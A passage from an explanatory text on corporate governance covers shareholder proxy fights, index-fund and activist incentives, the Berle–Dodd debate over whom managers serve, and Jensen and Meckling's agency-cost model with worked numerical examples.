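Courts have good reason for this restraint. If any of a company's thousands of shareholders could challenge any decision in court, nobody could run the company, and judges know less about baseball revenue than club presidents do. But under this rule, shareholders who think their directors are honest but mistaken have to rely on elections or persuasion.

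Shareholders can sometimes persuade managers to change how a company is governed. A federal rule lets shareholders put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. These votes are usually only advisory, but Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) report in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that companies commonly adopt governance changes that win a majority. Many companies gave up staggered boards this way. Only some of the directors on a staggered board, often a third, face election each year, so a challenger may have to win two annual elections to get a majority of the seats.

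### The fight for Standard Oil of Indiana

The contest in which Rockefeller removed Colonel Stewart in 1929 gives some idea of what it took to overcome these obstacles. *"Battle of the Century" in Whiting* (Banik, 2020) describes the oil deal that led to it. In 1921 four oil executives, including Stewart, set up a shell company that bought oil for $1.50 a barrel and resold it to the executives' own companies for $1.75. The shell company made more than $8 million, which the four divided among themselves in government bonds. After a Senate inquiry traced the bonds, Rockefeller asked Stewart to resign, but Stewart was still chairman about ten months later.

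Rockefeller held 14.5 per cent of the votes, far above any plausible break-even stake, but he could not dismiss Stewart because the board supported its chairman. So he had to win over enough of the other 58,000 shareholders to elect a new board. He hired Charles Evans Hughes, a former Secretary of State and presidential candidate, whose legal team published a 69-page case against Stewart. Rockefeller's father used his influence to bring in large blocks of shares, and most of the big-city newspapers took the family's side.

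Stewart had the advantage of running the company. He sought the support of the 16,000 employees who owned shares, and he could point out that the company had grown from $175 million to $900 million under his leadership. Time reported that during the fight his board declared a 50 per cent stock dividend and a cash dividend of $1.12½ a share. Banik puts the total at $332 million, but most of that must have been the stock dividend, since the cash comes to only about $10 million on 9.3 million shares. A stock dividend gives shareholders more shares in the same company without making them richer, but Means thought it might have a great psychological effect.

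At the meeting in Whiting, Indiana, shareholders voted 5,519,210 shares against Stewart and 2,954,986 for him. Rockefeller's own stake accounted for about 1.35 million of the winning votes. The other three-quarters came from other people, and they would have put him ahead of Stewart without his own shares. His stake gave him a reason to fight, but the victory depended on his lawyers, his name and his ability to reach other large holders. A holder of 0.34 per cent could not have bought any of these for $170,000.

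Most of the small shareholders wanted to keep Stewart as manager. He had said that he owed as much to a person with ten shares as to a man so rich that he hired experts to spend his income. Stewart's supporters outnumbered Rockefeller's by roughly two to one, but he lost because votes are counted by share. Rockefeller won as a large owner with the help of others, so the result was not a victory of many small owners over their manager.

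Shareholders voted about 91 per cent of all shares, which suggests that scattered shareholders are not simply too indifferent to vote. They voted after two wealthy camps had spent months presenting them with a choice, which nobody with a small stake could have afforded to do.

### Have large institutions solved the problem?

An institution that owns 5 per cent of a company holds well over the 2 per cent break-even stake in the example. Bebchuk and Hirst reported in 2019 that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together voted about a quarter of the shares in S&P 500 companies. One might expect free riding to matter much less with owners of this size.

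Gilson and Gordon argue that the problem remains when institutions hold the shares, because institutions themselves act for other people. They call institutions "rationally reticent", meaning that they are willing to respond to other people's proposals but unlikely to make their own. Suppose that an index fund has 3 per cent of its assets in one company and owns 5 per cent of that company's shares. If it runs a campaign that raises the share price by 10 per cent, its assets grow by 0.3 per cent before costs, and other shareholders get 95 per cent of the gain. Savers choose funds by comparing them with rivals. A rival that tracks the same index gets the same benefit without paying for the campaign, so the fund that ran it finishes slightly behind.

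Bebchuk and Hirst add the fund manager's fee to the calculation. In their example, an index manager holds a $1 billion stake for its investors, and better oversight would raise the stake's value by 0.1 per cent, or $1 million. If the manager charges 0.1 per cent a year, its fees rise by $1,000 a year, which is worth about $10,000 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Its investors would want it to spend up to $1 million on that improvement, but the manager would lose money by spending more than $10,000.

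The manager keeps 1 per cent of the gain on its funds' shares. In the earlier example, a $1 million campaign raises a company's value by $50 million. If the manager's funds held 5 per cent of the company, the campaign would bring their investors $2.5 million and the manager $25,000. Even if the funds owned every share, the manager would earn only $500,000, half the cost of the campaign.

Index managers also have reasons to avoid offending executives. They want business from the companies whose shares they vote, and they fear that politicians would restrict them if they seemed too powerful. An American investor who owns 5 per cent or more of a company and tries to influence who sits on its board must also make much fuller disclosures, which is expensive for a manager with thousands of such stakes.

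The three managers' conduct in the 2010s fits this account. BlackRock had 45 people overseeing companies, Vanguard 21 and State Street 12, and each manager held shares in more than 11,000 companies worldwide. On Bebchuk and Hirst's generous assumptions, BlackRock spent just under four working days a year on each $1 billion stake in an American company, and Vanguard and State Street each spent less than two days. Investors proposed roughly 3,800 people as directors of American companies from 2007 to 2018, and the three managers nominated none of them.

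The managers spent little, but these figures don't show that spending more would have paid for itself, because the 0.1 per cent improvement is an assumption. Bebchuk and Hirst's best evidence that it would is a study by Del Guercio, Seery and Woidtke of campaigns to withhold votes from directors. Within a year, a quarter of the targeted companies had forced out their chief executive, and operating results improved significantly. Some of those companies may have been about to change course anyway.

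Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon reply that index funds also compete with funds that pick shares, which gives them a reason to improve governance across the market. They add that an index manager can study a question once and apply the answer to thousands of companies. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock point out that even a tiny fee on enormous holdings gives an index manager more reason to vote carefully than most other shareholders have.

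Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the incentive can be significant in absolute terms, but argue that it is still far smaller than investors would want. The replies are persuasive on recurring questions, such as whether boards should be staggered, but much weaker on whether a particular company has a bad strategy, because the answer for one company is of little use for the next.

Measured incentives look stronger than those in Bebchuk and Hirst's example. Lewellen and Lewellen (2022), in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance*, estimated that in 2017 the average institution stood to gain $129,000 a year in fees if one of its holdings rose by 1 per cent. The figure was $19,600 for holdings in small firms and $307,600 for holdings in large firms. Tuck School of Business' *Why Institutions Should Be Active Investors*, an account of the research, describes the incentives of large and arguably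 passive institutions as comparable to those of many activist investors. If the $129,000 a year continued indefinitely, it would be worth about $1.3 million today at a 10 per cent discount rate. That would pay for the campaign in the example if the $50 million were a 1 per cent gain.

Part of the difference is that Lewellen and Lewellen also count the new money that good results attract. Bebchuk and Hirst think that an index manager draws none of this money from rivals that track the same index, because the rivals' results improve equally. If they are right, the average of $129,000 applies more to funds that pick shares than to index funds.

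More recent data show a good deal of contact between institutions and companies. *The Economics of Investor Engagement* covers eleven large institutions, four of them mainly passive, from 2019 to 2023. Each engaged with an average of 318 companies a year, about 12 per cent of its portfolio, and the dollar value of its stake mainly determined which ones. But a phone call or an email counts as engagement, and the institutions reported the figures themselves.

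Aggrawal, Litov and Rajgopal (2023) found that the three largest fund managers' choice of which companies to contact was virtually unrelated to financial performance, and that the fund managers were no more likely to vote against management at those companies. Large holdings seem to get more attention than small ones, but badly run companies do not seem to get more than well-run ones. Brav and his co-authors surveyed the research on passive funds and call the funds' effect on governance "very much unsettled", because some studies find that these funds reduce company managers' power and others find the opposite.

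### Activist funds

Activist hedge funds specialise in the work that most institutions avoid. They look for a badly run company, buy a significant stake well short of control, and press for a change, first in private and sometimes through a proxy contest. With 6 per cent of the company in the example, such a fund would gain $3 million from its $1 million campaign. Since it can't win a vote with 6 per cent, it has to convince the institutions. Gilson and Gordon therefore see the two kinds of investor as complementary, because activists pay to develop a proposal and institutions decide whether it goes ahead.

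An activist earns this profit only on shares that it buys before the price rises. Investors in American companies used to have ten days to disclose that they had acquired more than 5 per cent of a company's shares. Gilson and Gordon opposed a shorter deadline because activists would be able to buy fewer shares before the price rose, and so would have less reason to start a campaign. The SEC nevertheless cut the deadline to five business days, starting in 2024.

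Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) agree that activists have much better incentives than index managers, but doubt that activists can make up for index managers' passivity. Activists take on only large problems that they can fix quickly, and companies often do badly for several years before an activist arrives. A campaign to fix a smaller problem may lose money. If the fix would add $10 million to a company's value, a $1 million campaign would pay only for an investor who owns more than 10 per cent of the company.

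John Coffee is more sceptical in *The Agency Costs of Activism*. He argues that proxy contests are few and that most campaigns end in a private settlement between the activist and the managers. Managers often settle because the chief executive's job is in danger, and the activist sometimes gets benefits that other shareholders do not. The institutions that were supposed to judge the activist's proposal then never get to vote on it. State Street, one of the largest shareholders in many of these companies, has criticised boards for quickly agreeing to appoint an activist's directors without consulting long-term investors.

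## Whose interests should managers serve when owners do not control them?

Most people who argue about proxy contests and index funds assume that managers should serve shareholders. Berle defended this idea in a 1931 article, *Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust*, and Merrick Dodd, a professor at Harvard Law School, challenged it the next year. Both started from the fact that shareholders in large companies could no longer direct the managers.

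### Berle against Dodd

A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit and may not use his powers to enrich himself, even if the trust document makes them wide. Berle thought managers held their powers on much the same terms. Suppose a company's charter lets the board issue new shares at any price. Directors who sell them to friends for half their value have obeyed the charter, but they have still taken money from the existing shareholders. Berle therefore wanted courts to test every corporate action twice, by the technical rules on whether the power existed and by rules of fairness like those that bind a trustee. *Who Is Adolf Berle, Jr. And Why Is Vice Chancellor Laster Quoting Him?* (2014) reports that a Delaware judge was still quoting this rule in 2014.

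In *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, Dodd (1932) agreed that the law should stop managers from using their positions to enrich themselves, but objected to the view that companies exist only to make profits for shareholders. He wrote that the law permits and encourages business mainly because business serves the community. Several centuries earlier, the common law had treated business as a public profession that owed adequate service at reasonable rates. By 1932 this duty survived mainly for railroads and other utilities. An interstate railroad had to treat all customers alike and could not issue shares, even to its own shareholders, without a federal board's consent. Dodd expected public opinion to push other companies in the same direction, especially on job security.

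Dodd's argument depends on the separation of ownership and control. Someone who owns and runs a factory can treat the workers better at his own expense. Dodd thought it hardly conceivable that shareholders who had never seen the factory would develop a professional conscience about it, so the managers would have to. His model was Owen D. Young of General Electric, who had said in 1929 that he saw himself as the trustee of an institution rather than an attorney for its investors. Young thought he owed duties to more than fifty thousand shareholders, nearly a hundred thousand workers, and the customers and general public. The shareholders were to get safety for their capital and a fair rate of return, which is less than all the remaining profit.

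Companies were already giving to charity. The New York Telephone Company had reportedly given $233,000 in three years, more than half of it for unemployment relief. Lawyers usually defended such gifts as a way of buying goodwill. Dodd answered that a gift can win goodwill only if the public is no longer sure that companies have no right to be charitable.

He claimed only that the law left room for managers to act this way. He noted that managers had a selfish reason to call themselves guardians of everyone, since otherwise the public might give the job of protecting workers and customers to somebody else. He also admitted that serving groups with conflicting interests might be an impossible task that gave managers "dangerous powers".

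Berle (1932) called Dodd's argument sound as economics and social theory, and said he had made it himself in 1930. He agreed that the heads of great companies acted more like "princes and ministers" than merchants, but said they did not think of themselves that way and nobody could make them carry out the duties of princes. He wrote that lawyers should keep managers' duty to shareholders until someone could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". If lawyers weakened the duty before then, he argued, managers' power would become practically absolute, and managers would satisfy their own claims before anyone else's.

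Berle thought that a great many people would suffer. He estimated that there were five to eight million shareholders, roughly 4 to 6 per cent of the population. Adding bondholders, people with life insurance or savings accounts, and all their families brought the total to at least half the country. Many of them relied on these savings for old age and sickness, and would need public relief if managers wasted the money. He also predicted that if managers took whatever they could get, workers, investors and customers would learn to do the same, resulting in "economic civil war".

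Berle's warning is most convincing about self-dealing, where Dodd agreed with him. It is less convincing about wages and charity, because courts already let directors do nearly anything they could describe as good for shareholders in the long run. But Berle could fairly reply that each additional group managers may lawfully favour gives them another excuse. A chief executive who buys a rival because he wants to run a bigger company can say he did it to save jobs. Three years later, Dodd (1935) took up the problem of enforcement himself in *Is Effective Enforcement of the Fiduciary Duties of Corporate Managers Practicable?*, asking whether the duties managers already had could be enforced effectively.

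### The end of the 1932 book

Berle and Means finished *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* by asking who had a claim to a large company's profits. By the traditional logic of property, all of them belonged to the shareholders. But economists usually justified profit as a reward for risking money and for running a business well, and the shareholders of a company like the Pennsylvania Railroad only risked money. A return high enough to keep them investing would reward that risk, and paying them more could not improve the railroad's management because they did not run it.

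Berle and Means rejected the conclusion that the rest should go to the managers because they could run the company better. They argued that shareholders, by giving up control and responsibility, had given up the right to have the company run only for them. But managers had not thereby gained a right to run it for themselves, and had offered no acceptable argument for one. The community was therefore free to put its own claims first. If company leaders proposed a programme of fair wages, job security, reasonable service and stable business, and the public accepted it, shareholders would have to give up part of their profits for it.

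Berle and Means hoped that managers would become a "purely neutral technocracy" that divided a company's income according to public policy. They were willing to enforce shareholders' rights strictly, as a protection against plunder, until a convincing system of community obligations existed. As Bratton recounts, strict enforcement would then have to give way to that system.

People probably don't lose the right to have a business run solely for them just because they have no control over it. The child in Means's example has no power over the business, yet the guardian must run it entirely for the child. A holder of ten railroad shares also never had any control to surrender. Berle and Means could answer that the child had no choice, whereas the shareholder bought shares knowing that others would run the company, and could sell them at any time. That is a reason to think the shareholder needs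 less protection than the child. But to show that the public is entitled to whatever the shareholder is not, they would need an argument about what companies owe the public, such as Dodd's.

### Berle's concession

In 1953 the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld a gift of $1,500 to Princeton University by a company that made valves and fire hydrants. The next year, Berle wrote in *The 20th Century Capitalist Revolution* that his argument with Dodd had been settled in Dodd's favour, at least for the time being. In 1959 he explained that he had conceded only that courts and companies had adopted Dodd's view, and that he still wasn't convinced it was the right result.

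Later lawyers often treated Berle as the founder of shareholder primacy, the view that managers should put shareholders and their returns first (Sneirson 2011), and Dodd as the ancestor of corporate social responsibility. That description of Berle fits poorly with his 1932 reply to Dodd, in which he said that shareholders might one day have an equal claim with other groups, or rank behind workers, customers and the community.

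Shibata, in *Berle and Means' Joint-stock Corporation Thesis*, argues that the book was essentially about how to justify social regulation of giant companies. If so, critics who object that real managers are not neutral have missed its point. Diamond, who thinks the idea of a separation of ownership and control is mistaken, says that supporters of a broader duty have built on a neglected "pluralist" side of the book. The book's opponents also read it with a purpose. Gane (2022), in *Neoliberalism and the Defence of the Corporation*, describes the 1982 Stanford conference, where Means answered Hessen, as an occasion for neoliberal thinkers to define and defend the powers and freedoms of the corporation.

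Nodoushani recommends reading the book alongside the two men's other work, which seems right, since Berle's 1932 reply settles much of the dispute. Berle wanted managers to have enforceable duties to the community, and he supported their duty to shareholders until those community duties existed. People who think the community duties still don't exist can fairly cite him for keeping the duty to shareholders, but not for the view that shareholders deserve everything.

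### What would managers pursue instead?

If managers did not have to maximise profit for shareholders, economists needed to know what they would maximise instead. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), James Burnham, a philosopher and former Trotskyist, wrote that ownership without control meant nothing, because he thought the real owner of a factory was whoever decided who could use it and got a favoured share of what it made. He expected managers to pursue power and privilege and become a new ruling class, mostly by running states that owned the factories, as in the Soviet Union. Those aims are too vague to predict how a company would set its prices, and private companies with outside shareholders did not disappear as he expected.

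William Baumol proposed something more exact in 1959. He argued that managers maximise sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose that a company makes machines for $20 each and has no other costs. It can sell 40 of them at $60, but has to lower the price to sell more:

| Machines sold | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $1,600 |
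| 45 | $55 | $2,475 | $1,575 |
| 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $1,500 |

Shareholders would choose to sell 40 machines. Baumol's manager sells 45 if they will tolerate a profit as low as $1,575, and 50 if they will tolerate $1,500. Selling 45 instead of 40 costs the shareholders $25, but the 40 customers who would have bought anyway save a total of $200, and five more people get a machine. A manager who neglects shareholders for selfish reasons can therefore leave other people better off, at least in a market with little competition.

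Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers maximise the growth of the company because their pay, power and standing grow with it. But they avoid growth so wasteful that the share price collapses, since an outsider might then buy the company and dismiss them. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1967 that power had passed from top executives to what he called the technostructure, the engineers, planners and other specialists whose combined knowledge large companies need to make decisions. He thought these specialists first wanted enough profit to keep shareholders and bankers from interfering, and then growth in sales and some technical virtuosity.

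These theories are hard to test against each other or against profit-seeking, because a company that cuts its prices to sell more today may be hoping for larger profits in ten years. Baumol also relied partly on the belief that executives' pay depended more on sales than on profits. Wilbur Lewellen and Blaine Huntsman found the opposite in a 1970 study of top executives' pay at large American companies. Their result weakens the case that managers chase sales for the pay, but it does not rule out other motives, such as the prestige of running a big company.

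### Four arguments for the shareholders

The simplest argument for serving shareholders is that they own the company. Milton Friedman wrote in 1970 that an executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He argued that an executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the tax, though nobody elected him to do either. This is a good objection to executives giving away other people's money, but it is circular as an argument about what shareholders are entitled to. The company owns its factories, and a shareholder owns a share, which carries whatever rights the law attaches to it. The fact that shareholders own their shares therefore can't settle which rights the law should attach.

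Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that shareholders, as residual claimants, usually gain or lose the most from how well a company is managed, and so have the best incentive to see that managers decide well. But other people are at risk too. A machinist who has spent twenty years learning equipment that only one company uses loses a great deal if that company closes, and he cannot spread his working life over fifty companies as an investor can spread savings.

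Another argument is that managers need one aim that other people can measure. Suppose that closing a plant would add $5 million a year to profits and cost 400 people their jobs. A manager who must maximise the company's value closes the plant, but one who must serve both shareholders and workers can defend either choice, and nobody can later show that he failed. Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that someone told to maximise several things at once cannot make a reasoned decision. Easterbrook and Fischel thought that such a manager is accountable to nobody, which was also Berle's worry. But an easily measured aim can still be the wrong one, even for shareholders. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales pointed out in 2017 that many shareholders care about more than money, and might accept lower profits to prevent pollution that would cost more to clean up than the company gained by causing it.

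The efficiency argument is broader, because it claims that other people benefit too. If workers, lenders and suppliers all have contracts that protect what they are owed, a larger residual makes shareholders richer and nobody else poorer. Easterbrook and Fischel, who regard a company as a set of contracts, thought this made profit for shareholders a good guide to total wealth. But if the 400 workers in the plant closure lose skills and house values worth more than the company gains, profits rise while total wealth falls. Easterbrook and Fischel would reply that workers can bargain for severance pay in advance, and that legislatures can deal with harm to outsiders. Bargaining works for losses that people can foresee and negotiate over, but it works badly for a machinist who could not have known, when he took the job, which skills would become worthless.

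### The board as mediator

In 1999, Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout built a different theory on the machinist's problem. Suppose an investor, an inventor and a group of engineers develop a product together, and each puts in money or years of work that would be worth little elsewhere. If they fix each person's share in advance, everyone is tempted to slack off, because working less won't reduce their share. If they wait to divide the proceeds, they will waste time and money fighting over them. Blair and Stout argued that they may all do better by handing control to a board that none of them commands. The directors then act for the company as a whole, and their task is to keep the team together by giving each member enough to stay.

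This theory explains why shareholders cannot give directors orders and why judges are reluctant to second-guess directors' decisions. It explains elections less well, because in most American companies only the shareholders vote. Blair and Stout replied that scattered shareholders have little power over who sits on the board. The board's independence as a mediator therefore depends on shareholders remaining weak, and an activist fund backed by a few large institutions can threaten it.

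Lucian Bebchuk's main reply is that if managers are accountable to every group, no group can hold them to account. Taking power away from shareholders does not give any to workers or customers, who still cannot remove a director. More than thirty American states have laws that let directors consider employees, suppliers and others when they sell a company. In 2021 Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita published evidence on how managers use this freedom, from more than a hundred sales made under these laws to private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them at a profit. The companies' leaders bargained for higher prices for shareholders and benefits for themselves, but generally obtained no protection for anyone else.

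That is strong evidence against relying on managers' goodwill in a sale. It's weaker evidence against Blair and Stout, because the directors in these sales were not independent mediators. They still needed shareholders' approval, and many executives owned shares themselves. A board that workers helped to elect might bargain differently. It would also partly answer Bebchuk's objection, because the workers could vote a director out.

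### Authority without expertise

None of the arguments for shareholders' authority depends on shareholders knowing the business better than managers do. A residual claim gives shareholders a reason to care whether a new factory is a good idea, but it doesn't give them the ability to judge. Friedman assumed that an executive was an expert on making, selling and financing the company's products, but doubted the executive's expertise on inflation and other social problems. Easterbrook and Fischel expected shareholders to leave nearly all decisions to managers, because an investor with a small stake has little reason to study those decisions.

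A single measurable aim is most useful to an owner who knows little about the business, since anyone can read a profit figure. But when profits fall by 5 per cent, the owner still has to judge whether they would have fallen less under a better manager. Blair and Stout's directors have the same problem, because they are supposed to be impartial between the investor and the engineers but may understand the product less well than the engineers do.

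A court separated the two questions in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), before the Ford family owned all the shares. Henry Ford had said he wanted to share the company's profits with the public by cutting car prices, and the Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued for a larger dividend. The Supreme Court of Michigan held that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and ordered the company to pay. But it mostly allowed Ford's plans to expand the business, because they might prove profitable whatever he said about his motives. Dodd suspected that the judges also did not want to stop a socially important company from growing. The judges said they were not business experts, and they did not suggest that the Dodge brothers should decide how many cars to build.

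## What are agency costs, and who bears them?

Berle and Dodd argued about whom managers ought to serve. In the 1970s, economists began to ask how much it costs when managers serve themselves, and why people keep buying shares anyway. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the best-known answer in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They treated the separation of ownership and control as one of the costs of raising money from outsiders, which a founder can weigh against what the money will earn. They also argued that the founder who sells the shares bears this cost, rather than the people who buy them.

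### A company as a meeting point of contracts

Economics textbooks mostly treated a firm as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. Baumol and Marris had changed what it maximises but kept the single decision-maker. Jensen and Meckling objected that only individuals have aims. In their account, a company is a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus", or meeting point, for contracts with workers, suppliers, lenders, customers and shareholders, all of whom look after their own interests. The company's behaviour results from their bargains, much as the price of wheat results from many people's trades.

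Jensen and Meckling concluded that it is misleading to ask whether a company has a social responsibility. This only partly answers Dodd, who was asking about the duties of managers, who are individuals. The contractual picture also leaves some people out. A pedestrian run over by a company's lorry has no contract with the company, yet limited liability may leave him without full compensation. Jensen and Meckling admitted that their definition had "little substantive content", but thought it useful because it leads people to ask why companies have the contracts they do.

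Jensen and Meckling built largely on earlier work. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued in 1972 that firms exist because members of a team are tempted to shirk and somebody has to monitor them. Jensen and Meckling extended this argument from teams to all contracts. Robert Wilson and Stephen Ross had already written about principals and agents, and Ross had studied in 1973 which contracts would solve the principal's problem. Jensen and Meckling assumed that people solve it as well as they can, and asked what kinds of companies would result. The finance economist Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, regards this approach as the main difference from Ross's work, because it produced testable predictions about real companies.

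### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

Jensen and Meckling defined an agency relationship as a contract by which a principal engages an agent and delegates some decisions to him. This covers shareholders and managers, but not the child in Means's example, who never made a contract with the guardian. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

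The principal can spend money on monitoring. Jensen and Meckling count budgets, operating rules and pay schemes as monitoring, as well as observation. The agent can spend money on bonding, for example by hiring an independent auditor or accepting limits on his decisions. Such limits are costly even if they require no payment, because they sometimes prevent the agent from taking a good opportunity. Making every decision perfect through monitoring and bonding is rarely worth the expense, so the agent's decisions still differ somewhat from those that would be best for the principal. The residual loss is the money value of that difference. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss.

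Because agency costs are a sum, a company that spends a lot on auditors may have lower agency costs than one that spends nothing, if the auditing reduces the residual loss by more than it costs. Agency costs are also hard to measure. A company knows what it pays its auditors, but the residual loss depends on what it would have earned if its managers had made different decisions.

Jensen and Meckling thought agency costs exist in universities, unions and government offices, and at every level of management. They also applied the idea to two people writing a paper together, though neither is clearly the principal. But they analysed only the contracts between a company's top manager and the people who supply its money.

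### A founder sells half the company

Jensen and Meckling's main model is about perquisites, the things a manager enjoys at the company's expense. Their examples include a handsome office, gifts to charity, supplies bought from friends and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". They count only spending that does not pay for itself. A carpet that impresses customers enough to cover its cost is not a perquisite, but any extra thickness that only pleases the manager is.

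Suppose a founder owns all of a company that would be worth $100 million if he took no perquisites. Every dollar he spends on perquisites lowers the company's value by a dollar. Let W be his wealth and F his spending on perquisites, both in millions of dollars, and suppose his welfare is W + 4 ln F, where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra dollar of perquisites is then worth 4/F dollars to him, so the more he already has, the less he values another dollar's worth.

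As sole owner, he gives up a dollar of wealth for each dollar he spends on perquisites. He therefore spends until one more dollar of perquisites is worth exactly a dollar to him, which happens at F = 4. The company is then worth $96 million. Nobody else loses anything, because the $4 million he spent was his own money.

Now suppose the founder sells half the shares and stays on as manager. A dollar of perquisites still costs the company a dollar, but it costs him only 50 cents. In general, a manager who keeps a fraction α (alpha) of the shares bears α of each dollar spent. The founder now spends until another dollar of perquisites is worth only 50 cents to him. This happens at F = 8, and the company's value falls to $92 million.

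A naive buyer, seeing a company worth $96 million, would pay $48 million for half of it. The founder would then have $48 million in cash and shares worth $46 million. Counting his extra perquisites, he would be about $0.77 million better off than he was as sole owner, and the buyer would have lost $2 million.

Jensen and Meckling assumed that buyers foresee this. They proved that a buyer will pay for a fraction 1 − α of the company only that fraction of the value he expects it to have after the manager has responded to owning a smaller stake. The proof compares the price with what the shares will then be worth. Suppose the manager sells half the company and his spending then reduces its value to $92 million. A buyer who paid $47 million would have paid too much, because half the company is worth only $46 million. If he paid $45 million, the manager would have sold the shares for less than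 they are worth. Only $46 million satisfies both of them.

At that price, the founder has $46 million in cash and $46 million in shares. His total equals the company's new value whatever fraction he sells, because (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′, where V′ is the value after the manager has responded. He had $96 million before, so he bears the entire $4 million fall. But he enjoys the additional perquisites, so his welfare falls by only $1.23 million. Jensen and Meckling call the fall in the company's value the gross agency cost and the fall in the founder's welfare the net agency cost.

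The founder will therefore sell only if having $46 million in cash instead of shares is worth at least $1.23 million to him. It may be worth that much if he has a profitable investment he cannot otherwise afford, or if he worries about keeping all his savings in one company.

Having to sell shares can also discourage investment. Suppose an expansion would cost $10 million and add $10.5 million to the company's value if perquisites stayed the same. A founder with enough money of his own would go ahead. But if he had to sell shares to pay for it, he would be left with half the company and would take another $2 million of perquisites. The company would gain $0.5 million from the expansion and lose $2 million to the perquisites. Since he would value the additional perquisites at only about $1 million, he would be better off not expanding.

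Jensen and Meckling thought that reduced effort was probably a more serious problem than perquisites. A manager with a smaller stake may make less effort to find new ventures, or may avoid a promising technology because it would be too much trouble to learn. The same reasoning applies as with perquisites, because he bears all the trouble but gets only a fraction α of the profit.

### Why a manager would ask to be monitored

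Suppose an outside audit costs $0.5 million and limits the founder's perquisites to $5 million. The company is then worth 100 − 5 − 0.5, or $94.5 million, and buyers will pay $47.25 million for half of it. The founder is $2.5 million wealthier than he would be without the audit. After allowing for the perquisites he gives up, his welfare is $0.62 million higher, so he has reason to write the audit into the contract himself.

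| Arrangement (all figures in $ million) | Perquisites | Company's value | Founder's wealth | Founder's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 4 | 96 | 96 | 101.55 |
| Sells half to a naive buyer | 8 | 92 | 94 | 102.32 |
| Sells half to a buyer who foresees the change | 8 | 92 | 92 | 100.32 |
| Sells half and accepts the audit | 5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 100.94 |

With the audit, gross agency costs are $1.5 million, made up of $0.5 million in monitoring costs and a residual loss of $1 million. The founder bears the cost of the audit whoever pays the auditor. If the shareholders pay, they offer less for the shares, and if he arranges the audit himself as a form of bonding, his company is worth less by the same amount. He therefore wants the work done by whoever can do it most cheaply, which is often the managers, because they already collect most of the figures for their own use. Jensen and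 Meckling thought this explained why companies would voluntarily publish accounts and hire independent auditors.

The founder would reject some audits that would make the company more valuable. If this one cost $1.5 million, the company would be worth $93.5 million rather than $92 million, but he would miss his perquisites more than he would enjoy the extra $1.5 million. He also has to worry that outside shareholders will monitor him too much. They get nothing from his perquisites, so if monitoring were free they would cut even the $4 million that he was happy to pay for as sole owner. Jensen and Meckling recognised this problem in a footnote and assumed that the contract states exactly how much monitoring the shareholders may do.

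### What changes when a company borrows

A founder could avoid the conflict with outside shareholders by keeping all the shares and borrowing the money the company needs. Jensen and Meckling asked why so few large companies are financed this way. They answered that nobody would lend $100 million to a company in which the owner had invested $10,000. The owner would be like someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake of his own.

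Suppose a company owes $100 million and must choose between two projects. One is certain to bring in $110 million, and the other has an even chance of bringing in $200 million or nothing. The safe project leaves $10 million for the shareholders. The gamble gives them an even chance of $100 million or nothing, which averages $50 million, so they prefer it. The lenders get $100 million from the safe project, but only $50 million on average from the gamble. Together, shareholders and lenders expect $10 million less from the gamble.

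Lenders who foresee this will pay only $50 million for the promise of $100 million, if they ignore interest and care only about averages. The founder then has $50 million from the loan and shares worth $50 million, for a total of $100 million. If he could convince the lenders that he would choose the safe project, they would pay $100 million and his shares would be worth $10 million, for a total of $110 million. He therefore bears the $10 million loss, just as he bore the loss from perquisites. If he can give a convincing guarantee for $4 million, he will end up with $106 million. If the lenders can check on him for $3 million, he will let them and end up with $107 million.

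The conflict disappears if the company owes less than $20 million, because the shareholders would then prefer the safe project. It also disappears if the owner holds the same fraction of the debt as of the shares. Someone with half of each would expect $55 million from the safe project and $50 million from the gamble. Jensen and Meckling noticed that such arrangements seemed uncommon in large companies, and suggested that a manager's salary may already work somewhat like a debt the company owes him.

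Lenders often put conditions in the contract, such as limits on dividends and further borrowing. To remove the conflict completely, the conditions would have to cover nearly every decision, and Jensen and Meckling thought the lenders would almost have to run the company themselves. Bankruptcy is another cost of debt. Warner studied eleven railroads that failed between 1930 and 1955 and found that fees to lawyers, trustees and other professionals averaged 2.5 per cent of a railroad's value three years before it failed. That is quite low, but it leaves out managers' time and lost business. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that customers will hesitate to buy a large computer if its maker might not survive to maintain it.

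A founder who needs outside money therefore has to weigh two kinds of agency costs. The more shares he sells, the more tempted he is by perquisites, and the more he borrows, the more tempted he is to gamble. Jensen and Meckling expected him to choose the mixture of shares and debt with the lowest total agency cost. They did not know the exact shapes of the cost curves, which only evidence could settle, but they made some predictions. In bars and restaurants, where managers can easily steal or slack off, they expected managers to own all the shares and borrow the rest of the money they needed. They expected public utilities to borrow heavily, because regulators leave their managers little room to gamble, and conglomerates to borrow less, because they can easily buy riskier businesses.

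### The assumptions that matter

Some of Jensen and Meckling's assumptions, such as the absence of taxes, only keep the mathematics simple. Others affect who bears the costs.

Outside shares carry no votes in the model. That was true of the shares most Dodge Brothers investors bought in 1925, but not of shares in the Pennsylvania Railroad. If outsiders could vote, a founder who sold too many shares might lose his job, which would give him another reason to keep a large stake. Jensen and Meckling left the effect of voting rights for later work, along with the difficulty scattered shareholders have in acting together.

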